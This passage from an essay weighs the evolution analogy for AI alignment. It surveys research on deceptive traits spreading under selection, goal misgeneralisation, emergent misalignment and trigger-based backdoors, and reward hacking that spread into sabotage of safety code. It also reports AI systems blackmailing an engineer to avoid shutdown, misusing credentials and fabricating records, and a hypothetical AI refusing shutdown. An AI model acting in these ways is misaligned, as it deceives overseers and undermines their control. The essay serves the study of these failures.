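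Breeding is also indirect, like natural selection, because the breeder still selects a genome rather than a mind. A breeder can strengthen a dog's tendency to enjoy human company but can't write into its genome an idea of what people want from a companion, and nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. Breeding mostly rearranges traits that the animals already have. Direct training doesn't have this restriction, so developers can probably shape a system more precisely than the example of breeding suggests. The restriction may also have protected breeders, because a dog whose mind changes slowly, within the limits of what dogs are like, has few ways to surprise them.

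### Selection among trained models

AI development involves some literal selection. Developers train several versions of a model, test them, build on the ones they like and discard the rest.

This kind of selection helps only if deceptive models fail the test more often than other models do. Suppose a tenth of candidate models are deceptive. If the test stops half of these and passes 90 per cent of the others, only about 6 per cent of the models that pass are deceptive. But if deceptive models are good at tests, and 95 per cent of them pass compared with 60 per cent of the others, the share rises to 15 per cent. Repeating the test on the descendants of the models that passed would raise it further.

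Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated many rounds of such selection. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". A belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its real value to the world, and it counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value. Models with higher scores leave more copies. In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

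1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between test score and real value. The share is 25 per cent if the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0) and about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8.

With ρ = 0, selection raised the deceptive share from 25 to about 35 per cent. With a perfect test, the deceptive share ended at zero. The average test score was roughly 0.4 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the scores could not have told the two populations apart. Stricter selection made little difference to the final result, but when Eicher let beliefs mutate between generations, it raised the scores a great deal while the models' real value fell slightly.

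In another version, Eicher drew a tenth of the starting beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and about 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. These two figures can't be used to calculate the rise, because some beliefs from the simulation's "neutral" cluster also raise the score and have negative value. The deceptive share at the start was therefore higher than a tenth.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value when done on its own. Evaluators who got better at judging real value reduced deception, but the models' test scores fell, which a company might be reluctant to accept. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points and raised real value, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear whether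 all three are necessary.

The simulation assumes that deceptive beliefs exist from the start, and its models can't reason about the test or plan to pass it, so it gives no estimate of how often real training produces deception. But it shows that selection can spread a deceptive trait without any model intending to deceive, as long as the trait raises the score.

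## What training the whole network directly does and does not secure

A dog breeder can change a dog's mind only by choosing which genomes to pass on. AI developers train the network that does the thinking, and optimists about alignment rest much of their case on this difference. Their claim has three parts:

1. Gradient descent changes the parameters that hold a system's values, while natural selection could change only the genes that set up human learning.
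2. A pretrained network already has concepts of what people want, because it has learned from human text. Ancestral humans had no such concept of genetic fitness.
3. Developers decide what to reward, and they can penalise any bad behaviour they see.

The optimists conclude that developers can give an AI system the values they intend much more reliably than natural selection could have made humans want genetic fitness.

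All three parts are largely true, but they secure less than they seem to. Having a concept does not make it a goal, since a network that can describe kindness can describe cruelty just as well. Supporters of the breeding comparison concede this but point out that training often does connect concepts to behaviour, as when a chatbot recognises that a user is distressed and responds gently. And developers can penalise bad behaviour only if they see it and recognise it as bad.

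Training the whole network leaves three problems unsolved. The reward may be wrong, many networks with different goals may fit the same training data, and a good fit in training does not determine what a network will do under distribution shift.

### A very small model with all three gaps

Suppose a model chooses between possible responses by giving each a score:

score = w₁ × (is it true?) + w₂ × (does it please the user?) + w₃ × (does it delete a file?)

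For each question, yes counts as 1 and no counts as 0. The model learns to predict the reward, and it gives the response with the highest score. In training, true responses always please the user and get a reward of 1, while false ones never do and get 0. The model can only write text at this stage, so no response deletes a file.

Let the loss be half the squared error, and let w₁ start at 0.1 and w₂ at 0.7. A true, pleasing response scores 0.8 but earns 1, so the error is −0.2. The slope for each weight is the error times the answer to that weight's question, so both slopes are −0.2. The weights rise equally until they reach 0.2 and 0.8, where the loss is zero. If they had started at 0.7 and 0.1, they would have ended at 0.8 and 0.2, also with zero loss. One of these models gives most weight to pleasing the user and the other to truth, yet they give the same scores on every training case.

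Gradient descent could change every weight, but the training data contained no information about the difference between w₁ and w₂, so that difference never changed. The table shows where the first model ends up if developers add a third kind of training case.

| Training cases | w₁ (truth) | w₂ (pleasing) | Score of an unwelcome truth | Score of a pleasing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and pleasing always agree | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
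| Also unwelcome truths, with a reward of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Also pleasing falsehoods, with a reward of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Including unwelcome truths in the training examples settles the question in favour of honesty. In the last row, the people giving the rewards missed the falsehoods, so the reward was wrong, and gradient descent fitted it exactly.

The third weight, w₃, keeps its starting value because no training response deletes a file, so its slope is always zero. If developers later let the model operate a computer, how readily it deletes files will depend on a number that training never changed. In real networks, though, the same parameters affect many behaviours, so training on text also changes what a network does with a computer, for better or worse.

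Natural selection has the same gaps. Two inherited goals that lead to identical behaviour leave the same number of copies on average, so which one spreads depends on drift. Training the whole network directly does not cause these gaps, and it closes them only if somebody finds the right training case or corrects the reward.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin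 and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small lead may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, so the agent may have learned nothing about coins.

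Varying the coin's position in a few training levels was enough to correct most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a fix that needed even less variety, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch it from anywhere.

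Natural selection could also use the 2 per cent of coins that are placed randomly, but less efficiently than gradient descent, because the right mutation would have to arise and then survive. Suppose an agent's fitness is the number of coins it collects. An agent that ignores coins still hits about 55 per cent of the randomly placed ones, so it misses about 0.9 per cent of all coins. By the formula for new mutations given earlier, a single mutant that pursued coins would have less than a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the population.

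Other cases were harder to repair. In a maze game, a mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse learned to go there. Langosco and colleagues then changed the training so that the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and going to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep pursuing an imperfect substitute for the intended goal even when that substitute sometimes fails during training.

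In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. As with the red doors in the imagined maze, the training data never showed which feature mattered.

The game closest to the human case had keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It had come to pursue keys, which were useful only as a means, much as people want food for its own sake.

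The CoinRun results also count against the idea that training a whole network directly gives it one consistent goal. Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted its future reward. The two learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location.

In all these games, training the network directly made no difference to which goal the agent acquired, because no method that learns only from rewards could have distinguished the goals. The remedies used extra information about the situations the agent would face later. *CoinRun* also describes an agent called ACE that kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin was in new places. ACE went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

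These agents started from random parameters and, unlike language models, had no concept of what their designers wanted, so experiments on them test only the first part of the optimists' claim.

### Insecure code and a general change of character

A small amount of bad training can affect a language model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Nature Asia, the journal publisher's regional site, summarises the results. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original. When asked for philosophical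 thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

In the emergent misalignment described earlier, the training examples were equally consistent with a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged and with a generally malicious model. Gradient descent moved towards the malicious one, at least in part, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found no strong alternative that kept the bad behaviour narrow.

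The control experiments suggest that the model learned from what the examples implied about the writer as well as from the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code with an educational purpose. In the educational version, described in the original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learns to write flawed code, but doing so is helpful because the user wants the flaws, whereas slipping them into the work of somebody who hasn't asked for them is malicious.

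The optimists' second point therefore applies to harmful behaviour too, since a network with rich concepts of human character can learn either "be helpful" or "be malicious" from a few examples. How the behaviour spreads remains unclear, according to Nature Asia, but several later studies suggest that narrow training strengthens a harmful persona that the model had already learned to imitate from human text.

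*Emergent Misalignment* also describes models that learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models showed misaligned behaviour only when the trigger was present, so somebody who tested them without knowing the trigger would see nothing wrong. This is a clear case of the distribution shift problem.

Natural selection also changes traits that were not selected for, because one gene can affect several traits. But an animal's fitness depends on its whole life, so a gene that made a hunter slightly better at tracking but hostile to its own children would usually disappear. The fine-tuning scored only code, so nothing counteracted the wider change. Direct access to every parameter probably hurt here, because it allowed a short training run on one task to shift the model's whole character, which would take a breeder many generations.

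### Cheating that spread, and one line of instructions

Betley and colleagues supplied the bad examples on purpose, but in ordinary development a wrong reward can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones whose tests a model could pass by cheating.

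The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users, and when the researchers gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

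In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable for these tasks. The model cheated almost every time and earned the same rewards, but its misconduct elsewhere was 75 to 90 per cent lower. As with the security class, the training strengthened the same acts, but they no longer implied that the model was breaking rules.

Pope's advice not to reward AI systems for bad actions remains sound, and preventing the cheating also prevented the spread. This result refines that advice by showing that the same reward for the same action can teach a network different things, depending on how the network interprets the action. Changing the instructions did not stop the cheating itself, so a developer who wanted honest code would still need a better test.

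Natural selection favours whatever works, so it also has the wrong-reward problem, as the bullying hens showed. This remedy would not have been possible with the hens, because they could not understand an instruction that pecking was acceptable only during the experiment. Training the whole network directly spread the effects of the faulty reward to the rest of the model's behaviour, but the model's grasp of language made a partial remedy possible.

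### Rewarding good conduct in one field

The same tendency to generalise can help developers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations used to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered fifteen traits in twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering. A second model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

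The researchers compared the two models on 53 tests of alignment, safety and health that other people had built or OpenAI already used. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three.

A narrower experiment gives better evidence of transfer. All the special conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. One of those tests gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is much better but still poor.

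To test whether a change of topics in the training data could have produced these gains on its own, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The reward therefore mattered, which supports the optimists' view that developers can shape a model by choosing what to reward.

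The good behaviour was also fairly hard to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give dangerous medical advice, much as Betley and colleagues had trained theirs to write bad code. On a test of general misalignment, the score fell by 0.36 for a model without the special training, but by only 0.08 for the model with it. However, the first model had not been through this round of reinforcement learning, so some or all of the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

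Their data also give a reason not to treat alignment as a single quality. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only about 0.11, so a model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely than others to do well on another.

Natural selection can also produce useful side effects, but only when the same genes affect several traits. Training the network directly helped here because developers could describe the traits they wanted in words, reward them in one field, and rely on the network's existing concepts to extend those traits to other fields.

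### Teaching the reasons

In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown, a failure that the company's usual training had missed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how to correct this failure and considers whether safety training had encouraged it, whether some other part of training had, or whether the safety training had not extended to such situations.

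Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the last explanation was largely right. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, while the tests had the model use software tools. Like the small model whose third weight never changed, Claude fell back on what it had learned before. They think it treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In one test, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a different name.

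The obvious correction was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15 |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with reasons | about 30 million | 3 |
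| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The first attempt, training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well, did little to reduce misconduct. For the next, the researchers added instructions that led the model to discuss its values as it decided what to do, then removed the instructions before training on the results. The model made the same decisions in these examples as before but explained them better, and misconduct fell to 3 per cent.

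The training on advice is more impressive because it looked so different from the tests. In those examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. Yet this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer used in the training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

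Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on test-like dilemmas, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

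This weakens the third part of the optimists' claim. When developers penalise the bad behaviour they see, it can disappear from the test that revealed it while the underlying problem remains, and the developers then know less than they did before.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material was about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

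In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models should have, and only then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. Similarly, the small model's starting weights determined which goal it learned, because the examples did not. Developers can therefore use pretraining to influence which values or goals a model adopts when their examples leave this open, but they can also do so by accident, for instance by training on a lot of fiction about murderous machines.

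Natural selection had the same difficulty with unfamiliar situations, but it had no way to explain to an animal why it should, for example, care for its young. Human parents can explain a rule to a child, who often applies it to cases they never mentioned, so this kind of training most closely resembles upbringing rather than evolution. Direct training helped, but the second row of results shows that it can still accomplish very little, even when it targets the right behaviour.

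Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods protect against a bad reward. They would still expect a model to learn to cheat if its training environments encouraged cheating. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and do not know how the methods will scale.

### Mixed results by the end of 2026

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the same company published a less optimistic assessment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

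The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on the behaviour alone, and they got their good results after trying many variants and keeping the best. Developers cannot yet predict which training will carry over, so they have to try it and see. Success on a chosen set of tests also does not guarantee much beyond them. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an Anthropic system that, by August 2026, was devising and testing its own alignment training. It improved the model on all ten kinds of misbehaviour the company measured. But each improvement was on a benchmark for that particular fault, which the article points out does not show how the models behave elsewhere.

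Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow lesson spreads too far, and these failures to generalise, in which it does not spread far enough, both happen because the training examples leave the model's wider behaviour open. The same insecure code can come from a malicious model or from one with a single bad habit, just as the same refusal to blackmail can come from a considerate model or from one with a single good habit. The network's earlier training and its simplicity bias strongly influence which model results, so an engineer who can adjust every parameter still needs to know which one the examples will produce.

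### Behaviour that nobody sees in training

Developers cannot put a model into every situation it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, and some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use. Suppose testers watch 10,000 runs and see no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 0.03 per cent, they would still see none about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, 100 million runs would produce about 30,000 serious failures.

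OpenAI therefore also uses other AI agents to search for failures. These agents alter the task and the surroundings, watch what the model does, and try again. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and that made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Developers can then penalise these failures in training.

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for and found, to its surprise, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests were still informative.

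Developers can't learn by trial and error in situations where an AI system could successfully go rogue, because the first error might be a catastrophe. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these situations "dangerous inputs". Developers have to train on safe situations instead, including fictional ones like Anthropic's blackmail tests, and hope that the good behaviour carries over. A correct reward would not remove this problem, because the system would never have received it in the dangerous situations themselves. Natural selection could continue after individual animals failed in dangerous situations, because others survived, but a developer whose system gained lasting control would have no second attempt.

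In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes niceness that lasts from niceness that ends when betrayal becomes worthwhile. The two look the same in training, so rewarding nice behaviour strengthens both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretrained model's behaviour is 45 per cent lastingly nice, 5 per cent nice only while it pays, and 50 per cent rude or incoherent. If training removes all the rude and incoherent behaviour, the model looks much better, but its behaviour is now 90 per cent lastingly nice and 10 per cent conditionally nice, the same nine-to-one ratio as before.

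Byrnes thinks the ratio is favourable in today's language models because they learned mostly by imitating human text, and kind people in that text seldom turn out to be plotting. He expects the ratio to worsen as developers rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards success at tasks. He thinks a future system trained entirely this way would have no lasting niceness unless somebody designed a reward that produced it. Natural selection also had no imitation stage to start from, but it eventually produced social instincts.

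If Byrnes is right, some of the good results with language models come from imitating human text in pretraining and would not transfer to a system trained directly but only by reward. The experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues count somewhat against this view, because rewards for good conduct improved behaviour well outside the training data. But their model had already learned from human text, so they did not test a system trained only by reward.

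People who think well of current models disagree about whether the good behaviour will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human, but he is still very worried about later systems.

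## How much the human case can support

People still turn to the human case mainly because they worry about later AI systems. Experiments on today's models can't show how models with much greater capabilities will behave, whereas humans did become far more capable than the animals around them. People use the human case as a counterexample, as an estimate of how often training goes wrong, and as a forecast of how AI will go wrong, but it supports these uses to very different degrees.

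### A counterexample, a rate and a forecast

The human case is enough to refute the claim that optimising a mind for something always makes it want that thing. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says this was the original purpose of the comparison. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also accepts evolution as an existence proof. But one counterexample does not show how often optimisation fails in this way, which could be one time in a thousand or every time.

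To estimate how often training fails, you need a group of comparable cases that includes both human evolution and the training of future AI systems. Suppose such a group exists, and that you start by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Observing one failure in one trial raises the average estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, but leaves a one in four chance that the true rate is below 50 per cent.

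Even that weak estimate of the failure rate could be close to 100 per cent or close to zero, depending on what counts as a trial and as a failure. If every animal species is a trial, and failure means not pursuing genetic fitness for its own sake, all of them failed. If failure means behaving in ways that hold back reproduction, most species succeeded and humans who use contraception are an exception.

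Forecasting how AI will fail requires still more, because the two processes must share the mechanism that produces the failure. One such forecast, drawn from the sucralose example, is that an AI will find easy substitutes for whatever its training rewarded. In the LessWrong discussion, defenders of the comparison list other parallels. A species adapted to a narrow niche does badly elsewhere, much as a network that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics, and networks trained to withstand hostile inputs generally do worse on normal inputs.

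A critic in the discussion objected that people found these parallels after they knew how networks behave. The example of learning rates supports the objection. Engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and the critic saw nothing like this in evolution. A defender replied that complex organisms have lower mutation rates per DNA base, so somebody clever could have predicted the practice. When the critic doubted that a rate that rises and falls would work better, defenders cited theoretical work in which it does. Because the analogy fits both results, an engineer can't use it to predict which to expect.

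The critic also points out that natural selection and gradient descent find different kinds of solution. A mutation can set off a chain of millions of steps in a growing body, and it can survive selection if those steps use little of the animal's energy. A language model has far fewer steps available. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, with its 126 layers, performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each token, although it can extend its reasoning by writing it out. So even if AI systems acquire unintended goals, the human case is a poor guide to what those goals will be.

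### The car maker with landmines for hubcaps

Pope wants to drop the human case from forecasts altogether. He imagines engineers trying to build reliable cars. Somebody warns them that their cars may explode once the cars are powerful enough, because cars from EVO-Inc. sometimes did. The engineers find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from these explosions. If they ignored the cause, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

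His general rule is that if we understand the mechanism behind what happened in human evolution, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, we should not use evolution to forecast how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. He applies similar reasoning to human goals, which he thinks diverged from genetic fitness because selection acted only on the genome and the rest came from learning.

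The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would discard nearly all reasoning from precedent. People usually understand something about why a past event happened, and the cause is rarely present in exactly the same form in the new case. He also argues, using the car example, that if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the market and build the best cars in the world, that would be worth knowing when deciding whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

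An air crash illustrates what each of them gets right. If investigators trace it to a faulty valve, we learn little about the engines of aircraft without that valve, but we do learn something about how often manufacturers miss faults. Mowshowitz's reply about the cars relies on a shared cause of this second kind, since all car makers are human organisations. Natural selection is not an organisation, so we can't use the human case to judge how careful AI companies will be.

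But Pope's rule depends on its two conditions. Knowing one mechanism that could have produced the human outcome doesn't show that the mechanism was necessary. Agents that ran past the coin were trained directly, with no genome involved, and still learned the wrong goal, so removing indirection removes only one of the causes of divergence.

### An illustrative calculation

Probabilities can show how far a known mechanism weakens the human case. Compare two hypotheses, with invented odds:

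- General divergence: a process that optimises a capable mind for one thing will give it other goals, whatever the process.
- Special causes: this happens only where some feature of the process makes it likely, as indirection did in human evolution.

Suppose you begin with even odds. General divergence would certainly have produced the human outcome. If special causes is the true hypothesis, indirection alone would have produced it with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of general divergence after seeing the human case is

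0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

| Chance that indirection alone would cause the human outcome (q) | General divergence, from even odds (%) | General divergence, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 36 |

The human case should hardly change the mind of someone who thinks indirection made the human outcome almost inevitable, but it should matter a great deal to someone who thinks selection could easily have produced minds that pursue fitness, despite working through a genome. Much of the disagreement over the analogy is therefore about q, which nobody can measure because we can't rerun human evolution.

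The right value of q also depends on which human outcome needs explaining. It is probably high for the fact that people don't value genetic fitness as such, since no ancestor had the concept. It is lower for the fact that many people have fewer children than they could raise, since selection could have strengthened the wish for children.

Mowshowitz argues that the human case must be evidence because the opposite outcome would have been. If civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years, and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, it would be absurd not to become more optimistic about AI. This is correct, but it doesn't make the actual outcome strong evidence. Suppose general divergence and special causes start out equally likely, and would have produced the human outcome with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9. Finding that humans pursued fitness would then have cut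 the probability of general divergence from 50 to 9 per cent. The actual outcome raises it only to 52 per cent, because both hypotheses predicted that outcome.

### The sharp left turn

A second use of the human case concerns abilities as well as goals. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that some AI system will begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He notes that humans landed on the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering, and that they didn't begin to eat and have sex for the sake of genetic fitness when they became able to reason about it.

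He illustrates the prediction with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to let designated operators remove it from a game, and it answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works in new situations, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

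Soares also gives a reason that doesn't depend on humans. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks training keeps pushing a system towards general competence, while no comparable force pushes it towards the goals its developers prefer. He adds that the leap doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

The prediction has two parts: that an AI's abilities will leap, and that its goals will fail to follow. Explaining the human leap doesn't settle whether an AI's goals would survive a leap in its abilities, and slow progress in AI would not guarantee good goals either.

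### Pope's figures

Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which preserves part of the learning that other animals lose at death. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection takes one step. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, about 120,000 updates' worth remains, and Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

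The arithmetic is right, but two of the inputs are guesses. One is the fraction that survives. If it were one part in ten million, the ratio would drop to 120. The other is that one brain update equals one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably accumulates information better, but the information limits described earlier suggest that it could be worse. If a brain update stores one bit and selection gains the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues' bound would allow, the ratio is 200, even with Pope's figure for how much survives.

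The anthropologist Charles Perreault tried to measure the difference in speed between cultural and biological evolution. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Over one year, the objects typically changed 1.5 times as fast as the bodies. Over 1,000 years they changed about six times as fast, with a typical dimension growing or shrinking by a factor of 1.42, against 1.06 for the animals. The objects also changed faster per generation.

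The choice of comparison matters a lot. Inside Science reports a dispute between Perreault and a team led by the biologist Armand Leroi, which compared cultural change with change in animals whose generations last about a year. Perreault thinks the team asked the wrong question, because human generations are far longer. Leroi expects that computers evolve very fast compared with living things, but his team had no suitable data on them.

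Perreault's later study, *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), gives a larger figure. It used maps of where nearly 6,000 species of land mammals live to work out how the area a group of mammals occupies depends on the group's age, number of species and range of body sizes. Ordinary mammals would need about 88 million years of diversification to spread as widely as humans did in about 300,000, which makes humans roughly 300 times faster, according to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026). They would also have split into some 2,200 species, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*.

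These studies measure the shapes of objects and the area humans occupy, while Pope estimated how quickly knowledge accumulates, so their factor of 300 doesn't refute his factor of 100,000. They support his view that culture changes much faster than genes do, but not his exact figure, which his argument doesn't need.

### What culture leaves unexplained

To apply Pope's rule, we need to understand why the human leap happened, and culture's role in it is less clear than his account suggests. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that cooperation, language, individual intelligence or a mixture of these might matter more.

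One reply to Pope is that animals already had ways of passing on what they learned. Many young animals imitate their parents, and about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. If passing on more knowledge had large benefits and no drawbacks, it is odd that it didn't evolve sooner. Perhaps animals could already pass on enough, but lacked something worth passing on, such as the first steps towards language or fire. A lucky discovery of that kind could also make AI progress jump, even though knowledge already passes easily from one AI system to the next.

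The archaeology doesn't settle the matter. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that chimpanzees have traditions but show no sign of building up tools of more than three parts over generations, and that nobody knows why the traits behind cumulative culture evolved only in some of our relatives. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes a loop in which tools and bodies changed each other. Large hand-axes appeared around 1.8 million years ago, and a bony projection that steadies the hand against heavy loads had evolved by 1.42 million years ago. The projection may have made the axes possible or been favoured by their use.

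This history also complicates the claim that human abilities leapt while selection barely acted. The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago, or 132,000 generations at 25 years each. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, or 30,000 to 5,000 generations. By the earlier formula, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 2,000 generations to spread, so selection had plenty of time to shape brains that already relied on culture. The claim is much closer to true for the 500 or so generations since farming began. Researchers quoted in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* argue that culture now solves problems before genetic change can.

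Byrnes finds a different gap in Pope's explanation. Progress requires producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit, and Pope's account covers only the first. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new information, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, discard it if it doesn't, and build on what remains. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do this in every field would keep creating new situations for itself, and that its goals would have to stay intact in each of them. On this view the human leap is still going on, rather than having happened all at once when culture appeared.

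So we only partly understand the human leap. We know enough to reject a simple forecast that AI will repeat it, but not enough to meet the first condition of Pope's rule.

### When AI systems do the research

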